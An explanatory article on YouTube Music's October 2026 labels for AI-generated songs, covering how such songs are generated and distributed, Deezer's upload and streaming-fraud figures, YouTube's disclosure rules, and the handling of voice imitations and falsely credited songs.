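# YouTube Music's labels on AI-generated songs, October 2026

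## How AI-generated songs reach YouTube Music

On 14 October 2026 YouTube Music, Google's music streaming service, began to label songs "created primarily using generative AI" (company announcement, quoted in Li, 2026, *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*). Listeners see a notice on the player screen when such a song plays and can tap it to read more. According to *Hate AI songs?* (McNeal, 2026), YouTube finds the songs with its own tools and with help from music companies. The labels will also appear in the main YouTube app.

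In an AI-generated song, the music, vocals or both come mainly from a generative model, which is software that has learned patterns from many recordings and uses them to produce new audio. In an AI-assisted song, people do most of the work and use AI for part of it, such as mastering the final mix. Each streaming service draws the line between the two differently.

### From prompt to song

The best-known song generators are Suno and Udio, two web services that require no musical skill. According to *Songs Made to Order*, an article from 2024, when both services were new, the user types a description and the service returns two versions of a full-band production with lyrics, singing and instrumental solos. Users can supply their own lyrics or have the service write them.

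The description a user gives a song generator can be very short. *How to create effective prompts with Lyria*, Google DeepMind's guide to Google's own generator, includes the sample prompt "A massive, anthemic rock song with an emotive male singer". A user can also start from a holiday photograph. Google makes Lyria and also runs YouTube Music, which labels AI-generated songs.

Suno's *Making Music* help pages list genres, specific instruments and voice styles among the details users can include in a description for more control over a song. A separate model called ReMi writes lyrics, and a feature called Personas carries the character of one song over into new ones. With these tools, users can give an invented performer a recognisable sound across a whole album.

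Suno replaced its older models with v6 on 9 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) reported that the company trained v6 from scratch, partly on data licensed from Warner Music, BMG and Believe. Suno also learns from its customers by producing two versions for every request, which lets it record which one the user preferred. Universal and Sony are still suing over the recordings used to train the older models. In a filing of 1 September, Suno admitted that it had taken training audio from YouTube, where many of the songs made with those models have since ended up.

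### From the maker's account to an artist page

A song made with Suno at first exists only on Suno's site, where other people can play it. To use it anywhere else, its creator has to download it, which requires a paid account. Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno and Warner set out this requirement in November 2025, along with monthly download limits for paying users. RouteNote, a company that delivers music to streaming services, pointed out that a limit of 20 downloads a month applies only to exporting songs, so a subscriber can still generate far more. Suno says the limits are meant to hinder "bad actors" who export music in bulk.

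She then uses a distributor, a company that delivers recordings and their credits to streaming services on behalf of artists, in return for a fee or a cut of the royalties. Streaming services generally take recordings from distributors and record labels rather than directly from individuals. She uploads the audio file and a cover image, then fills in a form with the title, the songwriter, the genre and the artist's name, which can be her own or made up. The distributor passes everything on to Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, YouTube Music and others, often in a single batch. Suno's terms let paying users release their songs commercially, according to Neon Music, and the songs earn royalties through the same channels as any other recording.

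When the delivery arrives, the service's software reads the credits, adds the song to the catalogue and lists it on the page of the artist named there. If no such page exists, the software creates one. Nobody at the service has to listen to the song first. The song can then appear in search results, in playlists and in the queue that plays automatically after the song a listener chose. Because the process relies heavily on the name in the credits, a false name can put a song on the page of a real musician who had nothing to do with it.

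### Disclosure, detection, labels and filters

A service can learn about the use of AI from the people who send the song or from the audio itself.

Disclosure is a statement by the uploader, record label or distributor that AI played a part. Since March 2026, Apple Music has asked labels and distributors to attach AI tags to what they deliver. In a newsletter quoted by AppleInsider, Apple described the tags to its partners as "similar to genres, credits, and other metadata". In August, Apple told partners that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label from later in the year, but only on songs delivered with the tag, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*. Spotify's AI credits also depend on what artists choose to declare. The company has conceded that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's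 *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026).

Detection means using software to identify AI-generated audio, whether or not anyone has disclosed it. Deezer, a French streaming service, checks for traces that generators leave in the sound, which people usually cannot hear. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) outlines this method.

The service then decides separately what to do with the information. A label, such as the one on YouTube Music's player screen, tells listeners about the use of AI but does not by itself hide or remove the song. A filter is a setting that removes AI-generated songs from what the service shows a listener. Deezer plans to introduce one at the end of 2026 that will remove such songs from search results, according to the company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). A service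 can also detect AI music without telling listeners anything about individual songs. Deezer did this in the first months of 2025, when its detection tool was running but it had not yet introduced labels.

### Two supplies in one app

YouTube Music differs from most of its competitors in where its music comes from. YouTube advertises over 100 million official songs, which labels and distributors supply in the way described above. It also advertises many live performances, remixes and hard-to-find recordings, many of them videos that people have uploaded to YouTube themselves.

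YouTube wrote its earlier AI rules for uploaded videos. The upload page includes a question about AI, which creators must still answer when they use realistic AI (YouTube, 2026). Since May 2026, YouTube has also labeled videos when its systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use" that the creator did not disclose. Creators who think a label is wrong can in most cases change it from the account that uploaded the video.

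Very little of this applies to a delivered recording. The "photorealistic" test is for images, and the only image that comes with most songs is the cover. Music Business Worldwide noted that the prominent label goes on AI footage that looks real, but not on stylised or animated AI footage. A music video could therefore get the label even if the band recorded the song in a studio, and a fully generated song with a cartoon video could go without it.

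The other difficulty is that the maker of the country ballad fills in her distributor's form and never sees YouTube's upload page. YouTube learns that she used AI only if the form asks, she answers truthfully and the distributor passes the answer on. She may also have no YouTube account from which to correct a mistake.

The same song can be in the app both as a recording delivered by a distributor and as a fan's lyric video or sped-up remix. A rule that relies on the distributor's credits would miss the fan uploads. Software that analyzes the audio could catch them, but it would also flag the generated background music in a cooking video, which few people would call an AI-generated song.

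### How much arrives

Deezer is the streaming service that regularly publishes counts of AI-generated music. The first count appeared in Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* (January 2025). Later counts appeared in Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), MusicRadar's *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (2026), and Deezer's own announcements of July and October 2026.

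| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | Music Business Worldwide |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | Music Business Worldwide |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | – | Music Business Worldwide |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | about 39% | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | about 44% | MusicRadar |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Deezer |
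| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

Dividing the counts by the shares gives the total number of tracks Deezer received, roughly 100,000 a day in January 2025 and 170,000 a day in April 2026. Without the AI-generated tracks, the totals are about 90,000 and 95,000, so almost all of the growth came from generated music.

The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that AI songs made up more than half of all uploads in June, but Deezer claimed this only for peak days in the notes to its July announcement. The October announcement repeats the July wording almost exactly, so its figure of "nearly 90,000" may be the June count again, which makes it weak evidence that the growth has stopped.

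Deezer's running total does not quite fit the daily counts either. The company says it detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, of which 13.4 million were from 2025. That leaves more than 28 million for eight months of 2026, but 90,000 a day would give only about 22 million. Deezer does not explain the gap. The total may include older tracks that the software found in the existing catalogue.

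### How much of it people play

Fully AI-generated music accounts for 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of these streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. By these figures, genuine listening to AI-generated songs makes up well under 1% of all streams.

AI-generated songs make up a larger share of uploads than of streams partly because the two figures measure different things. The upload figure covers a single day's new music, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of older songs. Any one day's new tracks would therefore make up a small share of listening even if people had made all of them. Deezer also leaves the tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it gives this as the reason for the low share of streams. A service that recommends AI-generated songs like any others could have a higher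 share. Still, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also found no lasting rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

Fraud explains why people upload so much music that few others want to hear. A streaming service usually puts part of its subscription and advertising income into a pool each month and divides it according to each recording's share of all plays. Suppose the pool holds $1 million and listeners play songs 99 million times. If a fraudster uses automated accounts to add another million plays of his own songs, he collects 1% of the pool, or $10,000. The pool has not grown, so that $10,000 comes out of what other artists would have received.

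A million fraudulent plays are harder to notice when they are spread across 10,000 songs than when they all go to one unknown song. AI generators make that many songs cheap to produce. Suno's limit of 20 downloads a month is an obstacle, because exporting 10,000 songs would take 500 monthly subscriptions, unless Suno sells extra downloads at a price that still leaves the fraudster a profit. In 2026 a musician from North Carolina pleaded guilty in a streaming fraud case that involved hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

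Deezer excludes streams it detects as fraudulent from its royalty calculation, so they earn nothing. It estimated that 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. If AI-generated tracks draw 1 to 3% of streams, and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for about a tenth to a third of the fraudulent streams Deezer finds. This estimate is rough because it combines a figure for 2025 with one published in 2026, but it suggests that most fraudulent streams still go to other music.

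All of these numbers come from Deezer and depend on its detection software, which it also sells to other businesses, and a large problem helps those sales. YouTube does not appear to have published comparable figures. Shortly before the label arrived, BGR's *YouTube Music Needs This One Key Tidal Feature* noted that no one knew how many of YouTube Music's 100 million songs were mainly AI-generated. Distributors commonly send the same release to many services, so YouTube Music probably receives much of what Deezer receives. Deezer's listening figures are a poorer guide to YouTube Music because Deezer has chosen not to recommend AI-generated songs.

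Deezer's newest figure, from 17 November 2026, gives indirect evidence about other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, collected elsewhere. One track is a low threshold, and people who switch to Deezer may not be typical listeners.

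## YouTube's AI labels before October 2026

YouTube set out its first rules on disclosing AI in November 2023, almost three years before the music label. The company wanted to stop viewers from mistaking invented footage for real footage. YouTube's *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* gave the examples of a lifelike video of an event that never happened and a clip of someone doing or saying something they never did. It mentioned songs only to say that some record labels and distributors would be able to ask YouTube to remove those that copied an artist's voice. The law firm Loeb & Loeb focused on these removals in the title of its summary, *YouTube to Crack Down on Deepfake Music* (2023).

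### What creators had to disclose from 2024

The requirement took effect in March 2024, when YouTube added a question to YouTube Studio, the site where creators upload and manage their videos. Creators had to answer yes if viewers could "easily mistake" the content "for a real person, place, scene, or event", according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. This included swapped faces, real buildings made to look as if they were on fire, and fake tornadoes heading for real towns. Creators did not have to disclose animation, fantasy scenes, colour filters, background blur, or the use of AI for scripts, ideas or captions.

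For most videos, the label appeared in the expanded description, which viewers had to open to read. YouTube put a more prominent label on the video itself only when the subject was sensitive, such as health, news, elections or finance. In its 2023 announcement, YouTube had threatened to remove videos from creators who consistently failed to disclose AI use, or to suspend those creators from the YouTube Partner Program, which shares advertising income with them. In March 2024 it put off enforcement to give people time to adjust. It relied almost entirely on creators' own disclosures at this stage, though it kept the right to add a label itself where undisclosed content might mislead. Boing Boing (2024) noted that YouTube admitted the rules would be hard to enforce.

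The help page accompanying the March announcement mentioned music, though the announcement itself did not. By May 2024 YouTube listed "synthetically generating music" among the things creators had to disclose, including music they made with its own Creator Music service. This requirement fit oddly with the page's definition of realistic content, which concerned real people, real events and believable scenes. A generated pop song involves none of these unless it imitates someone.

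In April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* still listed generated music among the content that creators had to disclose, along with concert recordings altered to make a popular singer seem to miss a note. Creators did not have to disclose effects that enhanced an existing recording, or the use of AI to repair a voice track or suggest ideas. Those exemptions cover some of the usual work on an AI-assisted song. By then, creators had been required for two years to disclose fully generated songs. When they did, YouTube added a line to the collapsed description. A song about heartbreak would not qualify for the more prominent label, which YouTube reserved for content about elections and health.

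### The May 2026 change

On 27 May 2026, YouTube moved its AI label and began adding it without waiting for creators to do so. The label now appears between the player and the description on ordinary videos, and over the picture on Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. This prominent placement used to depend on whether the topic was sensitive, but now depends on whether the content is photorealistic. A realistic generated clip of a surfer in Maui now gets the prominent label, although surfing is not a sensitive topic. Content that is unrealistic, animated or only slightly altered keeps its label in the expanded description.

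If a creator leaves the upload question blank and YouTube's systems add the label, the creator gets a notification in YouTube Studio. If the label is a mistake, the creator can in most cases correct it by going back to the question and selecting No.

YouTube does not describe any check on that correction before it takes effect, so a dishonest creator could presumably remove an accurate label in the same way. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the help page that followed the May change, describes the main deterrent. Creators who consistently fail to disclose may lose videos or their place in the Partner Program, and creators cannot change a label that YouTube applies after a manual review.

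Labels are permanent on content from YouTube's own AI tools, such as the video generator Veo and Dream Screen, which makes backgrounds for Shorts. They are also permanent on files with C2PA data showing that AI generated them entirely. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of how a file was made. YouTube's help page lists any content with C2PA metadata, not just fully AI-generated files, but this is probably loose wording, because C2PA data can also certify that a camera captured the footage.

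By March 2026 YouTube was already adding disclosures to videos made with its own AI tools and to videos whose C2PA data showed they were entirely AI-made. Neither method relied on the creator's word, but both required a record of how the video was made. Since May YouTube has also looked for signs of AI in the content itself, which helps it identify the many AI-made files that arrive without such a record.

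YouTube promised in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that a label "alone does not change how a video is recommended" or whether it can earn money. It had made much the same promise under the earlier rules. This gave creators less reason to lie about using AI, but it also meant that listeners who were tired of generated songs could not expect the label to reduce how many were recommended to them.

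YouTube has a separate policy that can cut off a channel's income. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) reported in July that YouTube had rewritten its guidance on "inauthentic content" without changing the rules. Content that cannot earn money includes AI-generated material that is built on unoriginal templates and gives "the impression of mass production". A channel with 400 near-identical generated lullabies could fail that test, as could a channel of human-made slideshows. One generated song that somebody had worked on for a month would probably pass. BGR wrote in September that YouTube had concentrated on reducing payouts for AI-generated music, but this policy targets repetition, and YouTube's examples are all videos.

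### Two uploads under the May rules

A YouTube video can carry a prominent AI label even when people wrote, played and sang the song in it. For example, a band might record a song in a studio and set it to lifelike footage of the members playing on a cliff top, made with a video generator from a company other than Google. The band has to disclose the footage because it shows a realistic scene that never took place. If the band answers yes to the disclosure question, the label appears directly below the player. If it leaves the question blank, YouTube's systems will probably detect the generated footage and put the label in the same place. If the band had used Google's Veo, it could never remove the label.

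Suppose someone asks Suno for a country ballad and uploads it over a single painted picture of a farmhouse. She also has to disclose that a generative model produced all the audio. If she does, YouTube puts a label in the expanded description, where listeners have to look for it. If she leaves the question blank, the song most likely goes out without a label, because the video has no photorealistic footage to detect. A lifelike generated portrait in place of the farmhouse might trigger the detection, but the label would then be there because of the picture.

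Music Business Worldwide saw this as an incentive for artists experimenting with AI visuals to choose a stylised or animated look. The incentive hardly matters to people who upload generated songs, since a still image is already the cheapest visual for a song.

YouTube's wording could be read more strictly. It described the prominent label as the format for photorealistic and "meaningfully AI altered or generated content", which surely includes fully generated songs. The help page also allows automatic labels on anything that YouTube's systems identify as AI-generated, without mentioning photorealism, although it links the label on the player to photorealistic content. In September, however, BGR found that audio tracks in the music app still had no AI labels.

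By the end of May YouTube had made the duty to disclose music clearer. Its help page now lists AI music "that's the main focus of the video" as the fourth main item creators must disclose, after the items about real people, real events and realistic scenes. Under this wording, creators must disclose an AI-generated ballad but not a generated tune playing behind a cooking lesson, although the examples further down the page still include "AI-generated music" without qualification. None of this applied to songs that distributors deliver.

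### What subscribers complained about

YouTube Music subscribers had been complaining publicly about AI-generated songs since January 2026, nearly five months before YouTube changed its video labels. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on a Reddit post by a user called vlastawa, who had opened the app to find that six out of ten recommendations were "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality generated material. On another day, every other song in an automatically generated playlist was AI slop. A thumbs-down blocked only that song, and more songs by the same "artist" would appear. vlastawa wrote, "Dear Google, that's not what I'm paying for," and had gone back to playing files from a personal collection about half the time. The post drew more than 370 upvotes, and one commenter advised checking the artist's page for implausible output, such as 545 albums in a year.

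Android Authority's *YouTube Music is getting flooded with AI slop* (2026) reported similar accounts a day later of the same invented performers appearing in different mixes. These posts are good evidence that some subscribers were annoyed and that the app's controls did not help them, but they cannot establish how common AI-generated songs were in recommendations. The six-out-of-ten figure comes from one person's screen on one day, and the people who posted judged mostly by sound, mentioning overly catchy melodies, strange mixing and an auto-tuned voice that kept reappearing under different names.

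Recommendations also depend on what each person has played before. PhoneArena's *YouTube Music is flooding playlists with "fake" AI songs* is a first-hand account of the same trouble, which the writer suspected began after listening to a single AI-generated song. If so, one subscriber could get little besides AI-generated songs while another got none. In a PhoneArena poll, 88% of respondents said they hated AI-generated music in their playlists and wanted only human-made songs. The published percentages are exactly what 101 votes would produce, and the voters were readers of an article about how furious subscribers were.

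PhoneArena's writer wanted YouTube Music to label AI-generated songs and let people switch them off in recommendations. An R&B listener quoted in the same article wanted to block whole accounts, because disliking one song after another had made no difference. Carrie Marshall, a musician, argued in TechRadar's *YouTube Music users are furious about AI slop songs* that every generated track recommended takes a place that a working musician could have had, though she did not object to AI as a studio tool.

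None of these articles included a reply from YouTube. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported that on 21 January YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named fighting "AI slop" a priority for the year. He was writing about YouTube as a whole, and he also promised to support good-quality AI content. In March YouTube's head of music, Lyor Cohen, told music companies in a letter that YouTube was "combating the spread of low-quality AI content". Subscribers could read both statements as sympathetic, but neither introduced a label or an off switch for AI songs.

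The app's closest response to AI-generated songs was a "Don't recommend artist" button, which a Reddit user found in June. Android Authority's *YouTube Music finally tests a block option for artists* (2026) reports that the button appeared only on the home page and didn't affect the playing queue or generated playlists, and that the user still saw artists they had blocked. YouTube may not have built it with AI in mind, since people had been asking for a way to block artists for years. Even a working version would do little against uploaders who can invent a new name for every album. BGR still described the button as a test in September.

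### YouTube's own music generators

While some subscribers were asking for fewer generated songs, YouTube was giving video creators more ways to generate music. Its Dream Track tool was generating music for Shorts by 2024. In April 2025, YouTube began offering Music Assistant, a free tool, to members of its Partner Program in the United States (Music Business Worldwide, *YouTube launches new AI music tool… that makes instant copyright-free video soundtracks*). The creator types up to 85 characters about the instruments, the mood and the kind of video, and gets four instrumental loops of about a minute each. Later that year, YouTube introduced Speech to Song, which turns dialogue from existing videos into music.

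On 1 May 2026, less than four weeks before the new labels, YouTube added another generator, this one for creators whose videos receive copyright claims over music. Suppose a travel video has a hit song playing in a café scene. Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files from rights holders, recognises the song, and its owner's claim may then stop the video from earning money or block it in some countries. The creator could already cut the scene, mute the song or use the Replace Song tool to swap it for one from YouTube's audio library. The new "Create" button generates four royalty-free instrumentals to use instead. The claim disappears once the creator has replaced all the claimed audio.

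The button was at first available only on computers in the United States, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube creators hit by music copyright claims can now replace tracks*. YouTube's *Remove copyright-claimed content from videos* explains that by November it worked in most countries outside the European Economic Area, but creators still could not write their own prompts. Music Business Worldwide said the button was likely to hurt companies such as Epidemic Sound, which license music to video creators who want to avoid copyright claims.

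It is unclear whether the travel video would then get an AI label. The creator does not have to disclose the replacement music, because it is in the background. But YouTube reserves the right to label anything made with its own AI tools, and those labels are permanent. On a strict reading of the rules, forty seconds of AI café music could permanently label a genuine travel video as AI. The instructions for Replace Song do not mention labels.

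On *AI*, a page about its general approach, YouTube says its goal is to "empower human creativity, not replace it". A button that replaces a human recording with a generated one fits poorly with that goal, although the creator's other options include silence. YouTube evidently objects to poor and mass-produced material, however it was made, so it has little reason to hold AI-generated songs back simply for being AI-generated. The labels it had introduced by May are consistent with this view, since they give viewers information without affecting recommendations.

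Independent artists have sued Google, alleging that it trained Lyria 3, the model it added to Dream Track in February 2026, on music they had uploaded to YouTube. Google responds that YouTube's terms of service give it a broad licence to use uploads, including for training, according to OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026).

A more cynical explanation is that YouTube tolerates AI content because it makes money from it. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*, an opinion piece from late summer 2026, argued that subscription services have to protect the artists their customers pay for, while YouTube earns its money from advertising and gains from every extra video people click on. The piece also complained that YouTube puts no badge on AI videos, although YouTube had been labelling photorealistic ones since May. The argument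 fits the main site better than YouTube Music, where many of the angriest listeners were paying subscribers who talked of leaving. If many did leave, even more joined, because the results that Music Business Worldwide cited in May showed the largest quarterly rise in paying subscribers since 2018 for YouTube Music and Premium, YouTube's ad-free subscription.

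## AI songs released under real artists' names

Some AI-generated songs carry the name of a musician who had nothing to do with them, and others imitate a musician's voice. Musicians may object to any of three things about such songs, and YouTube handles each differently.

Copying a recording means reusing the sound of an existing track, whether all of Adele's "Hello" or four seconds of it in a new song. Imitating a voice means making new audio that listeners would take for the artist's own singing. A false credit puts an artist's name on music the artist did not make. A generated ballad in Adele's voice, posted openly as "AI Adele", imitates her without copying a recording or falsely crediting her. A generated polka that imitates nobody is still falsely credited if it is delivered to streaming services under her name.

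### Copied recordings and "Heart on My Sleeve"

YouTube's strongest remedy, Content ID, applies to copied recordings. It has been in use since 2007 and produces billions of claims a year, according to MediaPost. The owner of a recording can block a matched video, collect its advertising income or track its viewing figures. Record labels and large distributors use the system directly, while independent musicians usually get access through a distributor. Any owner of a recording can also send YouTube a copyright removal request for a particular video.

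Content ID works only if part of the upload matches a file the owner has supplied. A generated song in a singer's voice is usually entirely new audio, so there is nothing to match. Similarly, American copyright law lets the owner of a recording stop people from copying the recorded sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them.

The gap became widely known in April 2023, when an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music, both artists' record company, got YouTube to remove it within days. Its copyright notice relied on a sample at the start of the track, a few spoken words that the producer Metro Boomin uses as a signature, though hardly anyone had objected to the sample. Without it, Universal would have needed a harder argument, perhaps that training a model on Drake's recordings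 infringed its copyright.

Four months later, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said Content ID could play an important part in detecting possible infringement in AI-generated songs (Fortune, 2023). The existing system could do this for songs that contained copied audio, but YouTube needed new rules and software for songs that imitated an artist, as Ghostwriter's did with Drake.

Copyright claims can also work against musicians. In November, International Business Times UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that YouTube had taken down a video by the musician Samantha Shokin after a copyright claim by Media Nov Records. She had recorded "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, so the company could at most have owned its own recording of the song. The company later withdrew the claim, and YouTube restored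 the video.

### Requests to remove an imitated voice

In November 2023, YouTube announced its first rule on imitated voices, which would let record labels and distributors request the removal of AI-generated music that "mimics an artist's unique singing or rapping voice". YouTube would consider factors such as whether the song was the subject of news reporting or criticism before deciding whether to remove it. Artists have to rely on the company that represents them to file these requests.

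YouTube initially offered its first protection against unauthorised imitations only to labels and distributors whose artists were taking part in its own AI music experiments. It said it would add others over the following months. In one of those experiments, Dream Track, selected creators could generate short songs in the voices of artists who had agreed to it. T-Pain, Demi Lovato and Troye Sivan contributed statements to YouTube's announcement, and T-Pain called working with the company "a great first step".

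Since July 2024, YouTube's privacy rules have allowed people to request the removal of AI-generated content that looks or sounds like them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube extends deepfake detection tool access to celebrities and talent agencies*. The imitation has to be realistic. When YouTube first described this process in 2023, it listed parody and satire as possible reasons to refuse a request, and it planned to consider whether the person complaining was uniquely identifiable.

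YouTube also warned that public officials and well-known people could face "a higher bar" when requesting removals. That makes sense for political satire but less so for music, where the most famous singers attract the most imitators. An unsigned singer, by contrast, may struggle to show that a generated voice is recognisably hers if few people know how she sounds.

Someone also has to find the song before anyone can complain about it. A large record company can pay people to search for imitations of Beyoncé, but a singer with 3,000 followers will probably hear about one from a fan, if at all.

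### The singing tool planned for Content ID

In September 2024 YouTube announced "synthetic-singing identification technology", which it planned to build into Content ID. TechRadar's *YouTube can spot those AI-produced faces and music tracks you're seeing* described a tool that would automatically detect AI-generated imitations of singing voices and alert the people using it. YouTube planned to pilot it with partners in early 2025 and release it more widely afterwards.

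Recognising a voice is harder than recognising a recording. Two copies of a recording contain the same sounds in the same order, even if someone has compressed one of them or slowed it down. An imitation shares only the qualities of the voice with the original, and the words and melody may be ones the singer has never sung. The software would also have to avoid flagging tribute acts, siblings and the many other singers who sound like somebody famous. YouTube does not appear to have published how it planned to do this, or how often the tool made mistakes.

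There is no public sign that the singing tool came into general use. YouTube may have run the pilot privately with a few record companies. In his March 2026 letter to music companies, YouTube's Lyor Cohen wrote that the company was "doubling down" on systems like Content ID to "build new guardrails for likeness detection", as Music Business Worldwide reported. This sounds like work in progress. By then YouTube was also promising to add voice matching to likeness detection, a separate tool that began with faces.

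### Likeness detection

Likeness detection searches new uploads for AI-made imitations of people who have signed up. YouTube began developing it in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and musicians, and tested it with popular creators such as MrBeast, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). In September 2025, YouTube said everyone in its Partner Program would get the tool over the coming months. By May 2026, after the latest expansion, almost any adult user counted as a creator and could sign up, according to Android Authority (2026).

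| Date | Who gained access | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A limited group of creators | Music Business Worldwide |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of politicians and journalists | Axios |
| April 2026 | Celebrities and talent agencies | Music Business Worldwide |
| May 2026 | Eligible users over 18, gradually | Android Authority |

To enrol, a person needs a YouTube channel, a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days, and YouTube does not offer the tool in every country. The software checks each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people. When it finds a possible match, the person can request removal under the privacy rules, file a copyright request, or archive the match and leave the video up.

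Content ID blocks a matching video automatically only if the rights holder has chosen that setting. With likeness detection, YouTube assesses each removal request and may refuse it. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* called this newer tool a detection and review system. It can also pick up genuine footage of the enrolled person, such as a clip that another channel has reposted, which the privacy rules do not cover.

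Likeness detection on YouTube covers faces but not voices. YouTube's help page describes only visual matching and says the company is "working to extend likeness detection to audio in 2026". AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*, a guide for creators that was online in late August, still listed audio detection as planned but not released. YouTube has prepared for audio detection by having people who enrol agree to let the company process the audio in their videos, and it may ask them for a voice sample later.

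Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, pointed out in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that people could already request the removal of fakes of their face or voice, and said that likeness detection would "scale that protection". So far it does this only for faces. PPC Land called the privacy complaint the only route available to creators who find a cloned voice. A singer can also ask her record label to request removal, if the label has access.

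For most delivered songs, the tool would have only the cover to check. It might in principle match a generated portrait of the singer, but it could not match a cover that doesn't show the singer's face. Dead artists can't be enrolled, because enrolment requires an ID and a selfie. Michael Jackson was among the singers imitated in the songs that Sony Music wants removed, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026). Sony has to find the songs that imitate him some other way.

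### The fake Eminem song

In early September 2026, someone uploaded a nearly 12-minute track called "I'm Back" to YouTube, with an AI-generated voice resembling Eminem's. Tangermann (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*, that it had drawn well over 100,000 views within about a week. In a search for "Eminem", it ranked above several of his real songs, including "Superman" and his own "I'm Back" from 2000.

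Many commenters believed the song was real. One wrote, "Really Proud of you Eminem!!" Tangermann thought the cheap beat and plasticky vocals should have given it away. Nothing in the title suggested a fake, and the video had no AI label. The description, which viewers had to open to read, called it a "fan-made audiovisual project". The lines Tangermann quoted from the description did not mention AI.

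The uploader should have declared the song under YouTube's disclosure rules, but YouTube's automatic labeling at the time would not have detected a generated voice. YouTube Music did not introduce its label for songs until five weeks later.

Eminem's record label could have asked YouTube to remove the song as an imitation of his rapping voice, if it had access to that process. He could also have filed a privacy complaint, though YouTube might have held him to the stricter standard for celebrities. Likeness detection could have helped only if he had enrolled and the video showed his face. Content ID would have found nothing unless the uploader had copied part of an existing recording. Calling the video fan-made didn't give the uploader permission to use Eminem's voice or name, but it might have made it harder to argue in a complaint that the uploader meant to deceive people.

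People who searched for Eminem by name found the imitation ranked above his own records. YouTube has not said why. Its search software may have ranked the song highly because it was a new video with a matching name and a burst of views.

### Songs on the wrong artist's page

Two days after that report, a new single called "Riding High" appeared on the Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. The band had not written, performed or released it. Maiberg (2026), a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media, explained in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* that he had made the song with a simple prompt to Udio, to test how easily a stranger could use a real artist's page. He also got the song onto the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. He did not name YouTube Music as part of the test.

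The weakness is the reliance on the artist name in the credits delivered with a song. Maiberg wrote that this weakness had existed for years and that people who make AI music were now exploiting it widely. Whoever delivered the song earns royalties when listeners play it expecting to hear the real artist. Maiberg found that neither streaming services nor distributors were taking responsibility.

"Riding High" was falsely credited to Lathe of Heaven. It sounded nothing like the band's earlier work, and the vocals did not resemble those of its singer, Gage Allison, so even a perfect detector of voice imitation would not have flagged it. Maiberg used a new recording, so the band had no copyright in the audio.

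YouTube Music also relies on delivered credits, so a similar song could in principle appear there, though Maiberg's test does not show that it would. YouTube's likeness and copyright tools would do little to help a band whose name was on such a song. Likeness detection offers a privacy request, a copyright request and the archive, and none of them is meant for a song with the wrong name on it. A copyright request would be improper unless the song also used something the band owned.

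The usual way for a band to correct a false credit is to ask the label or distributor that delivered the song to withdraw it. YouTube's description of a delivered track normally names that company after the words "Provided to YouTube by". Withdrawing the release should also remove it from the other services that received it. The band's own distributor cannot withdraw a song that another company delivered, but it can pass the complaint on to YouTube. A band with an Official Artist Channel, YouTube's page for recognised musicians, can also raise the matter with YouTube's support staff.

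It helps to specify whether the band wants the song separated from its page or the release withdrawn. If YouTube only separates the song, as it might for two genuine artists who share a name, the song may stay in the catalogue and still appear in searches for the band. Withdrawing the release solves the whole problem, but requires the cooperation of the company that delivered it. An independent band may have to explain several times that it has never owned the song, because the companies' forms are mostly designed for complaints from owners. A band with rights in its name may also be able to file a trademark complaint.

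### Sony's takedown requests

Sony Music has published the clearest figure on how common these songs are. Dennis Kooker, who runs its global digital business, said in London on 18 March 2026 that it had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs that used generative AI to impersonate its artists. He was speaking at the launch of an annual report by the IFPI, which represents the recording industry. The artists included Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists’ music for removal*.

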